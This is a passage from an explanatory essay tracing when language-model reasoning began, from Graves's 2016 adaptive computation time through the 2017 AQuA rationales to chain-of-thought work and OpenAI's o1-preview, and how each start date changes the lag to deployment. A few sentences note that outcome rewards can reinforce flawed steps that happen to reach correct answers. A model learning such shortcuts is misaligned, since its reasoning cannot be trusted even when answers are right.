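# When did language-model reasoning begin? Start dates from 2016 to 2022 and the lag to deployment

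## What is being dated, and what does the lag measure?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The public got its first one on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about when work towards such models began. Some trace the idea to a 2016 paper on networks that learn how long to compute, others to a 2017 paper on algebra problems, to two papers of 2021, or to the 2022 paper that gave "chain of thought" its name. The idea took about eight and a half years to reach a product if we count from the earliest of these papers, and a little over two and a half if we count from the latest. Anyone who uses past lags to guess how soon a new idea in AI will reach the market has to know which of these numbers to use, and why.

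### How a language model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design is the transformer, a neural network with a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through the stack once, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again.

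The amount of computation in one pass hardly depends on how hard the question is. Weng (2025) estimates in *Why We Think* that a pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A model with 10 billion parameters therefore performs about 20 billion operations for each token.

For a problem with several steps, the total number of operations matters less than how many can happen one after another. A language model does most of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel, but computes the layers in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates the serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, meaning the longest chain of simple operations between the input text and an output token. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound is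 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. From the shortest possible text to the longest the model accepts, the bound grows by 340 operations, or about 3%, to 11,662.

A model can get around this limit by writing down its steps. Once a token is in the text, the bottom layer can process it on the next pass, so a result from the top layer becomes input to another pass through the whole stack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer has no other way to carry information from later layers back to earlier ones.

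*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that writing intermediate steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth and manageable size can solve however long the input grows. If the same kind of transformer first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T logic gates can solve. The team also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. Modular addition, which can be done in parallel, needed very little depth. On the other three tasks (composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and working out the output of a circuit), models without written steps needed a great many layers or failed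 outright, while models with steps needed only a few layers. The theorem establishes what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. It doesn't establish whether ordinary training finds that setting, and the experiments test this only on artificial tasks.

*LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 Stanford lecture by Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, gives a small example. A child has 3 apples and her father has 2 more than she has. How many do they have together? The model's most probable reply was 5, which is only the father's share. In another reply, the same model first calculated that the father has 5 apples, then wrote 3 + 5 = 8. The first reply takes roughly three tokens and the second about thirty, so the model ran its stack of layers about ten times as often for the second. The 5 was also already in the text when the model reached the addition, so the next pass could use it.

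Extra passes are only part of the explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that models were about as accurate when they wrote a row of dots before the answer, in place of the steps, as when they wrote no steps. The content of the tokens seems to matter as well as their number. Spending more computation on harder inputs is easily confused with writing intermediate results in words, but a network can do the first without the second. In a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself as it moves along the text, serial depth can grow in proportion to the number of tokens without any legible intermediate steps. Researchers call this hidden extra computation latent reasoning. Much of the disagreement about when reasoning began arises because some writers mean the first idea and others the second.

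### Three ways to get the steps

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, or adds a phrase such as "let's think step by step", and the model works through the question in the same way. Zhou grants that this is simple and works, but objects that the examples have to suit the task and that the general phrase does much worse than examples do.

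Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Developers collect problems with human-written, step-by-step solutions and continue training the model on them until it is more likely to produce such solutions. The user then no longer has to ask for steps. Zhou is harsher about this method, judging that the result does not generalise well and that scaling up does not help much.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human solutions with the model's own attempts at each problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. The updated model then tries again. A training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

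A little notation makes the difference exact. Let x be the problem, z the written steps and y the answer. As Weng sets it out, the probability that a model gives answer y is a sum over every chain of steps it might have written:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

In fine-tuning, a person supplies a particular z and training raises its probability. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model samples z itself and the checker evaluates only y. The model can therefore learn steps that no person wrote down. It can also learn bad ones, because a flawed chain that happens to end in the right answer earns the same reward, as Bergmann points out in *What is a reasoning model?*, an explainer for IBM. The method also needs problems whose answers a machine can check, which is why Zhou ranks a reliable checker above the choice of learning algorithm.

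These methods are less distinct than the descriptions suggest. Developers can have a model write solutions, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune on the rest, which Weng regards as a rudimentary form of reinforcement learning. The apples problem comes from work by Xuezhi Wang and Zhou on models that had been neither prompted for steps nor fine-tuned. The correct, stepwise reply was already among the candidates, though not at the top. If that holds widely, all three methods bring out an ability that models gained in the first round of training on ordinary text, and no date marks when a model first had it, although one can date the methods for making a model use it reliably.

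A trained reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, to write a chain of thought before answering. Bergmann defines it more loosely as a language model fine-tuned to break problems into smaller steps before its final output. Taken literally, his definition would cover versions of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) that researchers fine-tuned on written solutions in 2021, so reasoning models would not have been new in 2024. But he also calls reinforcement learning the central innovation, so the narrower definition is probably closer to what people mean.

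The o1 model fits it reasonably well. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model, OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering. The announcement does not describe the reward. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, with fewer on simpler tasks.

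### The lag

The lag from idea to deployment is a subtraction:

lag = date of end event − date of start event

The end event is the release of the idea in a product, here o1-preview. The start event is the idea's first appearance.

The end date is easier to fix than the start date, because a company announces a product and puts it on sale on a particular day, and customers can confirm that it is available. Other releases could serve as the end date, but they are close together. Bergmann lists Alibaba's QwQ preview in November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in December and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Using one of these instead of o1-preview lengthens the lag by about two to four months, whereas moving the start from 2022 to 2016 lengthens it by almost six years.

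The idea of language-model reasoning has no single release date, because it appeared in pieces and under several names. Papers used "rationale" for a written solution that leads to an answer, "scratchpad" for working that a model learns to write out before answering, and then "chain of thought". A search for the current term misses work that used the earlier ones. People also look for precursors only after a method has succeeded, and which ones they find depends on which features of the method they consider essential.

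### How experts trace the ancestry

Weng's front page, *Welcome to Lil’Log*, lists Graves (2016), Ling and colleagues (2017) and Cobbe and colleagues (2021) under test-time compute, and Nye and colleagues (2021) and Wei and colleagues (2022) under chain of thought. If these lists are read as lineages, the wider idea began in 2016 and the narrower one in 2021. But the essay's history of written steps begins with Ling in 2017 and continues through Cobbe, Nye and Wei to reinforcement learning and o1-preview, without mentioning Graves. The essay thus supports three different starting years, depending on the question being asked.

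Zhou has been more consistent. His Stanford slides define reasoning as the intermediate steps or tokens between input and output, and cite Ling's 2017 paper for the definition, along with a 2020 paper on neural networks that operate symbolic machinery. Some sixteen months earlier, in December 2023, his *Teach Language Models to Reason* (Zhou, 2023) listed the predecessors of chain-of-thought prompting as Ling, Cobbe and Nye, in that order, and omitted Graves. In another lecture, Zhou (2024) said that Ling's team "pioneered" natural-language rationales for solving math problems. Princeton NLP's course slides, *Reasoning with LLMs* (2026), go a little further and call Ling's paper the first to use natural language for intermediate reasoning steps.

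These sources for 2017 are well informed but not independent, so the consensus is narrower than it looks. The Princeton slides credit Zhou and a colleague for their content. Zhou also co-wrote the 2022 prompting paper, which names Ling and Cobbe as its forerunners, and the paper by Li and colleagues, which cites Ling among the works that train models on steps.

Writers outside that circle often date the start later. Course slides from UT Austin count Ling among the earliest work on written rationales but draw their dividing line at 2022, with chain of thought on the more recent side. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as an extension of chain-of-thought prompting and dated the "think step by step" trick to a May 2022 paper. Bergmann gives the latest start, attributing the concept of a reasoning model to o1-preview, which would make the start coincide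 with deployment and the lag zero.

### Five tests for a start event

The dates in these accounts are all correct, so further argument about the word "start" is unlikely to settle anything. It is more useful to ask which properties of a trained reasoning model each candidate work already had, and whether it influenced later models.

1. **Learned computation.** The system spends more computation on some inputs than on others, and it learned from data when to do so. A programmer's fixed rule does not count, nor does a user who asks for a longer answer.
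2. **Written steps.** The system writes intermediate steps as text, and writes them before the answer. The order is important. When Wei and colleagues had models give the answer first and the reasoning after it, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.
3. **Trained behaviour.** The habit of writing steps is in the model's parameters, so that nobody has to prompt for it. Zhou remarks that prompting is an odd way to get reasoning, since no one ends a question to another person with an instruction to think step by step.
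4. **Outcome reward.** The model trains on steps that it wrote itself, and the correctness of the final answer decides which of them training reinforces.
5. **Descent.** Later reasoning models demonstrably build on the work, for instance by using its data or its method.

Much of the disagreement among the experts is about how much importance to give different features of reasoning. Choosing 2016 as the start means giving the most importance to learned computation. Zhou's definition depends on written steps, and Bergmann's date makes most sense for someone who regards reinforcement learning as the new development.

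Descent differs from the other tests because a work can closely resemble a modern reasoning model without having influenced it. If a paper described the whole method but nobody read it, the time from that paper to o1-preview would measure how long other people took to have the same idea, rather than how fast a known idea spreads. Descent is also the hardest of the five to establish. Bergmann notes that developers kept the training of the first reasoning models secret until DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own training methods in January 2025. For o1, the evidence has to come mostly from citations, datasets that reappear in later work, and what its developers have chosen to say.

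## Did it begin with networks that learn how long to compute (2016)?

The earliest of the usual start dates is March 2016, when Alex Graves of Google DeepMind published a paper on neural networks that learn how many steps of computation to use on each input. These networks do not write out any reasoning. Anyone who dates language-model reasoning from this paper must therefore think that the essential idea is to compute for longer on harder problems, and that today's models just happen to do this by writing text. That view is defensible, but it would be more convincing if later reasoning models derived from the method, or if hidden computation turned out to work as well as written steps.

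### How adaptive computation time works

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) observed that a problem can be quick to state but slow to solve, and that most networks don't account for this. His method, adaptive computation time (ACT), is designed for recurrent networks, which ordinarily update their internal state once for each item in a sequence. ACT lets a network update its state several times before reading the next item, and a marker attached to the input shows whether the item is new or a repeat.

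The network learns when to stop through an extra output, the halting unit, which gives a number between 0 and 1 after every update. For each item the procedure runs as follows:

1. The network updates its state and produces a halting value.
2. It adds this value to the earlier ones for the same item. If the total has reached 1 − ε, it stops. Otherwise it goes back to the first step. (ε is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments, which allows the network to stop after a single update.)
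3. Each update gets a weight. For all but the last, the weight is the halting value. The last gets the remainder R, the amount that brings the sum of the weights to exactly 1.
4. The final state and output for the item are weighted averages of the states and outputs from all the updates.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. After two updates the total is 0.8, short of 0.99. The third update raises it to 1.2, so the network stops. The third weight is the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the three updates gave outputs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the final output would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54.

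With no pressure to stop, a network would go on updating for as long as it could, since that postpones any mistake. Graves therefore added a charge for computation to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The charge for one item, its ponder cost, is the number of updates N plus the remainder R. In the example it is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The full loss is

L̂ = L + τ · P

where L measures the prediction error, P is the sum of the ponder costs over the sequence, and τ is a time penalty that the researcher chooses. With τ = 0.01, the example adds 0.032 to the loss.

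Learning depends on including the remainder, R, in the penalty. Gradient descent trains a network through many tiny adjustments, so it cannot directly reduce N, which is a whole number. R changes smoothly, and training reduces it by raising the earlier halting values. Once those values reach the threshold on their own, the network skips the last update and the penalty, N + R, drops suddenly. With first values of 0.4 and 0.58, the network needs a third update and the penalty is 3.02. With 0.4 and 0.59, it stops after two and the penalty is 2.6. Graves at first described the penalty as smooth, but corrected himself after several colleagues pointed out the jump, among them Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

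He also reports penalizing the expected number of updates instead of the total. The networks put nearly all the weight on the first update but kept computing, and they made the later states large enough to dominate the average despite their tiny weights.

### What Graves found

The clearest success was parity, the task of telling whether a list contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each list had 64 elements, of which a random number were 1 or −1 and the rest 0. The network received the whole list at once, so without ACT it had only one update to solve the problem. It got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates rose roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero elements. Of the results, this one most resembles a modern model writing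 a longer chain of thought for a harder problem.

Graves also tested ACT on three other synthetic tasks. On a task that required applying up to ten logic gates in a row, ACT cut the error from about 20% to almost nothing. ACT networks learned to add numbers of up to five digits at every time penalty Graves tried, and the most efficient used about one update per digit. On sorting, ACT cut the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. Graves acknowledges that he designed the first three tasks to suit the method, by packing a sequential problem into a single input.

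The fifth experiment used real text. Networks read Wikipedia one character at a time and predicted the next, a small-scale version of what a language model does. ACT made little difference to accuracy. The networks used their few extra updates in sensible places, with some at the spaces between words and more at commas and full stops. They used none on random ID numbers, where more computation could not have helped. This is probably the most important of the five results for the history of language models, and it gave researchers little reason to build ACT into one.

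Even on the synthetic tasks, the gains may not have come from learning when to stop. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) removed the learned stopping and had the network process every item the same number of times. With two passes per item, it learned parity in 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network took 53,000. With five passes, it learned addition in 514,000 steps, compared with 899,000 for an ACT network that averaged about five. Someone has to pick the number of passes, and two were too few for addition. But ACT needs tuning as well, because Graves himself says its behaviour is sensitive to τ.

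### The method's descendants

Within seven months, a follow-up, *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation* (Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2016), applied ACT to textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its opening example looks much like a chain of thought. The first sentence describes an elderly man near a bus stop using an umbrella for shelter in a thunderstorm, and the task is to judge whether it follows that an old man with a closed umbrella is sheltering under a bus stop. The researchers break the problem into four statements: the man, the umbrella and the bus stop are present; the weather is bad; he is sheltering from it; and he is doing so with a closed umbrella, which is false. But they wrote this chain for their readers. The network only shifted its attention among the words of the two sentences, for five rounds on average.

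The version with ACT classified 82.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 81.7% for the best version with a fixed number of rounds. Neumann and his co-authors attributed this kind of improvement to how ACT averages over rounds. Their own implementation of a simpler attention model did better than both, with 83.8% correct and fewer than half as many parameters.

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) brought ACT to the transformer. Their model replaces the stack of different layers with one layer that it applies repeatedly, and ACT sets the number of repetitions separately for each word. They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks about short stories, in which the model took in each sentence as a single item. The model averaged 2.3 repetitions per sentence when the answer depended on one fact in the story and 3.8 when it depended on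 three. A standard transformer trained on all the tasks together had an average error of 22.1%. Looping without ACT reduced this to 0.47%, and adding ACT reduced it to 0.29%, so nearly all of the gain came from the loop.

The evidence for ACT is stronger on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict a missing word from several sentences of context. Dehghani and colleagues measured a perplexity (an error score on which lower is better) of 319 with six repetitions for every word and 142 with ACT. The ACT model averaged 8.2 repetitions, so they also trained versions with exactly eight and nine, which scored 202 and 239. Extra repetitions alone therefore don't explain the improvement. But in machine translation, ACT made the results slightly worse, and the version that beat the standard transformer didn't use it.

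Later papers criticized ACT and proposed ways to rework it. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) called it an ad hoc approximation to a proper probabilistic model and objected that its loss is discontinuous. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) added that ACT is unstable and that its gradient is biased, because the penalty on computation is backpropagated only through the last step.

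In PonderNet, a halting value is the probability of stopping now, given that the network has not already stopped. The values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 from the earlier example would mean a 30% chance of stopping after the first step, 35% after the second (0.7 × 0.5) and 14% after the third (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4), with a 21% chance of continuing. The network uses these probabilities to choose at random when to stop, then gives its answer from that step, with no averaging. Banino and colleagues trained both kinds of network on parity problems with up to 48 elements, then tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right. ACT did no better than chance, which suggests that it had not learned a general procedure for computing parity.

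Other researchers left ACT out. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites a 2021 implementation of universal transformers that kept the loop but dropped learned halting, the most distinctive part of the 2016 paper. It describes this omission as part of a broader trend.

### Is there a line from ACT to o1?

Łukasz Kaiser is the main personal link between these papers and OpenAI's later work on reasoning. He co-wrote *Universal Transformers* while at Google Brain, and later *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, OpenAI's set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. OpenAI's credits for o1 name him as one of seven leaders of the reasoning research. Nobody else who wrote the papers by Graves, Neumann, Dehghani or Banino appears in the o1 credits or co-wrote the GSM8K paper. David Dohan, whom Dehghani and colleagues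 thank for his comments, was a core contributor to o1, but an acknowledgement is weak evidence of a connection.

Kaiser seems to have been involved in o1 early on. In *Jakub and Szymon*, a tribute to two OpenAI researchers, Altman says the two drove the initial ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough together with "Ilya and Lukasz", presumably Ilya Sutskever and Kaiser. So someone who knew ACT well was probably present when the project took shape.

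Kaiser didn't necessarily bring the idea with him. In *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk for OpenAI's public forum, Kaiser (2025) traces the history from recurrent networks to transformers to reasoning models without mentioning ACT or universal transformers. He says that models were solving about 35% of GSM8K problems and that, on the current trend, reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters, so he and his colleagues looked for a way to make models more powerful without adding layers.

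The omission is weak evidence, since Kaiser was speaking to a general audience and said he had no time to acknowledge everyone. The 2018 paper would also have suited the talk's theme, that progress comes from making computationally powerful models easier to train, because it presented a transformer able in principle to compute anything a computer can. Years of thinking about variable computation quite possibly prepared him to see the point of a model that writes for as long as a problem requires. That would be continuity in his interests, but there is no public evidence of continuity in method, such as a halting unit or a ponder cost inside o1.

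### Schmidhuber's earlier claims

If a general resemblance is enough to make 2016 the start, earlier work can always be found that qualifies too. Graves cites one example, the self-delimiting neural networks that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2012, in which a halting neuron ends an update. Graves explains that halting depends on a simple activation threshold and that no gradient with respect to halting time passes back through the network. Gradient descent therefore can't teach such a network when to stop. ACT's contribution was to make this learnable by gradient descent.

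Schmidhuber's own claim to have anticipated reasoning models is broader. In *On Learning to Think* (2015), he proposed a controller network that learns, by reinforcement learning, to query a second network that has learned a model of the world, and to use the replies. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, he wrote that it used elements of this design, of his 2018 refinement that merged the two networks into one, and of a 1991 procedure for transferring what one network has learned to another.

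Schmidhuber's claim has some merit, because a system that learns through reward to draw useful intermediate results out of a network with prior knowledge is in some ways closer to o1 than ACT is. But the 2015 paper is a theoretical proposal, its queries need not be words, and the similarity Schmidhuber pointed out ten years later doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI or DeepSeek built on it. Dating by resemblance would also push the start back beyond 1991. Neumann and colleagues describe ACT as a nearly differentiable version of a while loop, the instruction to repeat something until a condition holds, and programmers were using such loops long before anyone trained a deep network. Resemblance alone therefore can't settle the start date, and the evidence that later reasoning models built on Schmidhuber's work is no stronger than the evidence that they built on Graves's.

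### Can a model do the same work without writing?

The case for 2016 would be stronger if networks turned out to gain as much from extra computation that produces no text as from written steps. Chains of thought would then look like a workaround for getting more serial computation out of an architecture that has no loops. Graves, who trained networks to choose how much serial computation to do, would have a strong claim to the central idea. If the words contribute something beyond the extra computation, his paper belongs to a neighbouring line of research.

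Theory gives the silent version some support. Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2018 that a standard transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long input whose elements must be processed one after another. Their remedy was to loop the layer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) starts from the same defect, the lack of recurrence, and analyses written steps as the remedy. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little, and on standard assumptions it still can't tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the model gains substantial power on sequential problems. A theorem by Li and colleagues equates T written tokens with a circuit of T gates. In all three analyses, the model's power depends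 on how many steps it can take in sequence, and a loop can supply those steps as well as written text can.

Dehghani and colleagues note that the looped transformer gains its extra power from a number of repetitions that grows with the input, whether or not ACT sets that number. A fixed rule of one repetition per word would be enough. In theory, then, the extra power comes from recurrence, which is decades older than Graves's paper, and this weakens the case for 2016.

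The simplest way to test silent computation in a language model is to give it extra tokens that mean nothing. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had models process a series of identical "pause" tokens before answering. A 1-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks, by 18 points on the reading test SQuAD but only 1 point on GSM8K. The gains appeared mainly when both pre-training and fine-tuning included the pauses. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to solve two artificial problems using rows of dots. The models failed at these problems when they answered immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required detailed supervision. That may be why dots did nothing in the 2022 prompting experiments, since nobody had trained those models to use them.

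Dots should also help little on problems with many dependent steps, because of the model's structure. The dots are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in parallel. No result from the top layer goes back in at the bottom, so more dots add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

Looped models do add steps in sequence, and recent progress has come from them. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat a block of its layers any number of times before it produces a token. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions. The number of repetitions was random during training, so the design draws more on looping than on ACT. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained their models to set the number of repetitions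 themselves. Their models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched conventional models with up to 12 billion on a range of benchmarks.

Other researchers attach the mechanism to a model's internal states from outside. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) adds a small controller to a language model. At each step, the system shifts the model's internal state a little in a direction associated with more deliberate reasoning, and the controller determines whether to continue or answer. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* reports that by 2026, three lines of research that had developed largely separately had converged on repeating a single block of layers, with adaptive halting and some form of state that persists between repetitions. The paper traces one of these lines to Graves.

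Today's looped models descend from ACT. Whether they will replace models that write out their reasoning is an open question. A small looped model that beats conventional models of its size has not been compared with a model that writes for many minutes, like the one in Kaiser's talk that spent 23 minutes on an International Mathematical Olympiad problem.

Kaiser's talk also suggests some reasons why text may be hard to replace. A chain of thought is a memory as well as a computation. It grows as the model writes, and the model can look back at any part of it, whereas the recurrent networks in Graves's experiments had to fit everything into a state of fixed size. A model that writes can also put a search query in the middle of its reasoning and read the results. And reinforcement learning works on written reasoning because the model has already learned something about how to reason from an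 enormous amount of human text. Latent reasoning in a hidden loop has no comparable stock of human examples to start from. These reasons suggest that the words provide more than extra computation, though they don't rule out latent reasoning, and a model can use both.

### How the 2016 paper scores

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | Yes | The network learns from data how many updates to spend on each input. |
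| Written steps | No | Every intermediate result stays in the network's internal state. |
| Trained behaviour | No | Training shapes when the network keeps computing, but it writes nothing. |
| Outcome reward | No | The network learns by gradient descent on known answers and never samples steps of its own. |
| Descent | Weak | A co-author of one follow-up helped to lead the work on o1, but no borrowed method or data is known. |

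Of the tests that Graves's networks fail, they come closest to passing the fourth. Graves supplied only the correct outputs, so the network had to work out the intermediate steps itself, much as o1 did. But gradient descent could adjust every update in his networks directly. A model that writes has to pick a particular word at each point, which Kaiser gives as the reason reasoning models need reinforcement learning.

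The weak score on descent also raises a problem for the lag of about eight and a half years, which runs from the founding paper of one line of research to a product of another. If looped models are the true successors to the 2016 paper, the lag should end with the first product that relies on learned latent computation. Companies rarely publish their architectures, so outsiders may not know whether such a product has been released.

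## Did it begin with math models that write out their solutions (2017)?

In May 2017, fourteen months after Graves's paper, four DeepMind researchers published a model that wrote out solutions to algebra problems, in words and formulas, before choosing an answer. This superficially resembles what reasoning models do today, and counting from this paper gives a lag of seven years and four months to o1-preview. But the model relied on a built-in calculator, and similar networks without one did no better than guessing.

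### The two-kings problem

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) built a dataset called AQuA. They collected 34,202 multiple-choice problems like those in the GMAT and GRE, two graduate admissions tests. Crowd workers wrote about 70,000 more, each modeled on an existing problem. The team set aside 250 problems for development and 250 for testing, then removed near copies of these from the rest, which left 100,949 for training. Each problem comes with five answer options and a rationale, which averages 106 tokens. Some workers changed little more than the numbers, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

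One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn at random from a pack of 52 are both kings. The human rationale starts with the number of ways to choose two cards from the pack, 52C2 = 1,326. It then gives the number of ways to choose two of the four kings, which is 6, and divides to get 6/1,326 = 1/221, option C.

The model does not produce such a text directly. It generates a program, one instruction at a time, and the text is the program's output. An instruction names an operation and its arguments, and determines whether the result goes into the visible solution or into a hidden memory. There are 22 operations. The simplest just writes a given word. Others do arithmetic, count combinations, or convert numbers to text and back. The researchers show how a program would write the first line of the two-kings solution:

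1. Fourteen instructions write "Let s be the sample space. Then n(s) =", one symbol at a time.
2. The next instruction reads 52 from the question and stores it in memory as a number. Another writes it into the solution.
3. Three more write "C", "2" and "=".
4. The program reads back the 2 that it has just written and stores that as a number too.
5. The operation for counting combinations takes 52 and 2 and stores the result, 1,326. A last instruction writes 1326 into the solution.

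Once the solution reaches 1/221, another operation finds this value among the options and returns the letter C. After the model generates the marker that ends the rationale, the software allows it to produce only a letter from A to E, so the answer always comes last.

The fourth step most resembles a modern chain of thought, because the program uses a token from its own earlier output as an input to the next calculation.

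### Training on programs that nobody wrote

AQuA contains human rationales but no programs, so the model had to find the programs during training. Let x be the problem, y the human rationale followed by the correct letter, and z a program. Training tries to increase

P(y | x) = Σ_{z ∈ Z(y)} P(z | x)

where Z(y) is the set of programs whose output is exactly y. That set is far too large to add up, so Ling and colleagues sampled programs from the model and used the ones that reproduced the human text.

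A program sampled at random would almost never do so. The software therefore searched one token at a time. For each word or number in the rationale, it tried the available combinations of instructions and kept those that could produce that token with at most one intermediate value. The rationale makes this feasible by breaking a long calculation into short ones. Getting to 1/221 from the question takes many operations, but getting there from 6 and 1,326 takes only a division. The researchers report that their learner failed without rationales because there were too many possible programs to search.

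The formula looks much like the one for reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, where only the final answer has to match. In 2017, though, the model's output had to match every word of one person's solution, and only the underlying program could vary. Training would have treated a correct solution as wrong if it was worded differently.

### What the calculator contributed

The model chose the right option on 36.4% of the 250 test problems. A standard sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one string of tokens and writes another, scored 20.8%, and random guessing among the five options would give 20%. If the model guessed at random whenever it was stuck, it could solve only about one problem in five.

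Ling and colleagues say that the problems the model got right generally took one or two operations. In one, Billy cuts each cake into 10 slices and ends up with 120 slices, and the model writes that 120 / 10 = 12 cakes. They say that producing complex rationales correctly, such as the one for the two kings, remained unsolved. The program for that problem illustrates the method but is not evidence that the model could find such a solution itself.

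The standard network is important to this history despite its low score, because its design is closer to a language model's than that of the system that beat it. It also learned from the human rationales and wrote text before its answer, but it had no operations to call. Its rationales were often barely longer than "Answer should be D". When the researchers let it copy words from the question and from its own output, its perplexity on the human rationales dropped from 525 to 46. It had become much better at predicting the wording of a solution, but it answered only 20.2% of the problems correctly.

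In 2017, writing out solutions as plain text did not measurably improve a network's answers, even after it had learned to do so. All of the improvement over guessing came from the version with built-in arithmetic. This seems to me the most serious objection to a 2017 start, since reasoning models are supposed to get better answers from the text itself.

The model was also small, a two-layer recurrent network with 200 units per layer, and it learned English only from the problems. Long solutions needed programs of more than 400 instructions, too many for a graphics processor's memory, so the team trained on them in slices. Zhou groups the paper with Cobbe and Nye as examples of supervised fine-tuning, but in 2017 there was no pre-trained model to fine-tune, and he notes in his own 2024 slides that Ling's team trained from scratch.

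The case for 2017 is that Ling's model learned from examples to derive its answer from written steps. Earlier systems that gave explanations in words usually picked an answer first and then justified it. Zhou, who founded and leads Google DeepMind's reasoning team, took the key idea of his 2024 lecture, reaching the final answer through a series of small steps, from the abstract of Ling's paper.

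### Earlier systems that reasoned in code

If small steps are the key idea, they may not have to be in English. In his Stanford slides, Zhou cites not only Ling but also two papers he co-wrote on networks that write programs.

The earlier one is *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016). Its network takes a few examples of a text edit, such as "Barack Rogers" becoming "Rogers, B.", and writes a short program that performs the edit on new names. It solved 63% of tasks that were not in its training data, and 94% when the researchers sampled 100 programs per task. However, the program is the intended output, not a means of reaching one particular answer.

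The later paper comes closer to reasoning. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, trained a network to operate a simple machine with seven instructions. One task was to turn commands such as "jump around right thrice" into a list of actions. The correct instruction sequences weren't supplied, so the software searched for a sequence that led to the right output, trained the network on it, and moved on to longer examples. After training on outputs of at most 22 actions, the system got every test example of 24 to 48 actions right, while the best comparable networks got about 20% right.

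An even closer precursor appeared about six months before Ling's paper, which cites it. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that answers factual questions by writing a program in Lisp, a programming language, to query a large database. An interpreter runs each expression as soon as the network has written it and saves the result for later expressions to use. The training data contained questions and answers but no programs, so the network wrote its own and was rewarded according to how well each program's answer matched the correct one. The researchers also trained the network on the best program found so far for each question, then searched again with the improved network.

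This method, from 2016, already trained a model on its own steps with an outcome reward. It also had the familiar weakness of rewarding wrong steps that reach the right answer. For example, a program that looks up a person's place of birth earns full reward on a question about their place of death if the two are the same.

By the middle of 2017, researchers had systems that wrote out solutions in ordinary language and separate systems that were rewarded for steps they generated themselves. Someone who counts code as written reasoning could reasonably put the start in 2016. But a chain of thought in ordinary language isn't limited to a fixed list of operations, while the database system had only four functions, which let it look up and compare facts but not plan, check a result or change approach.

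### Explanations from 2018 to 2020

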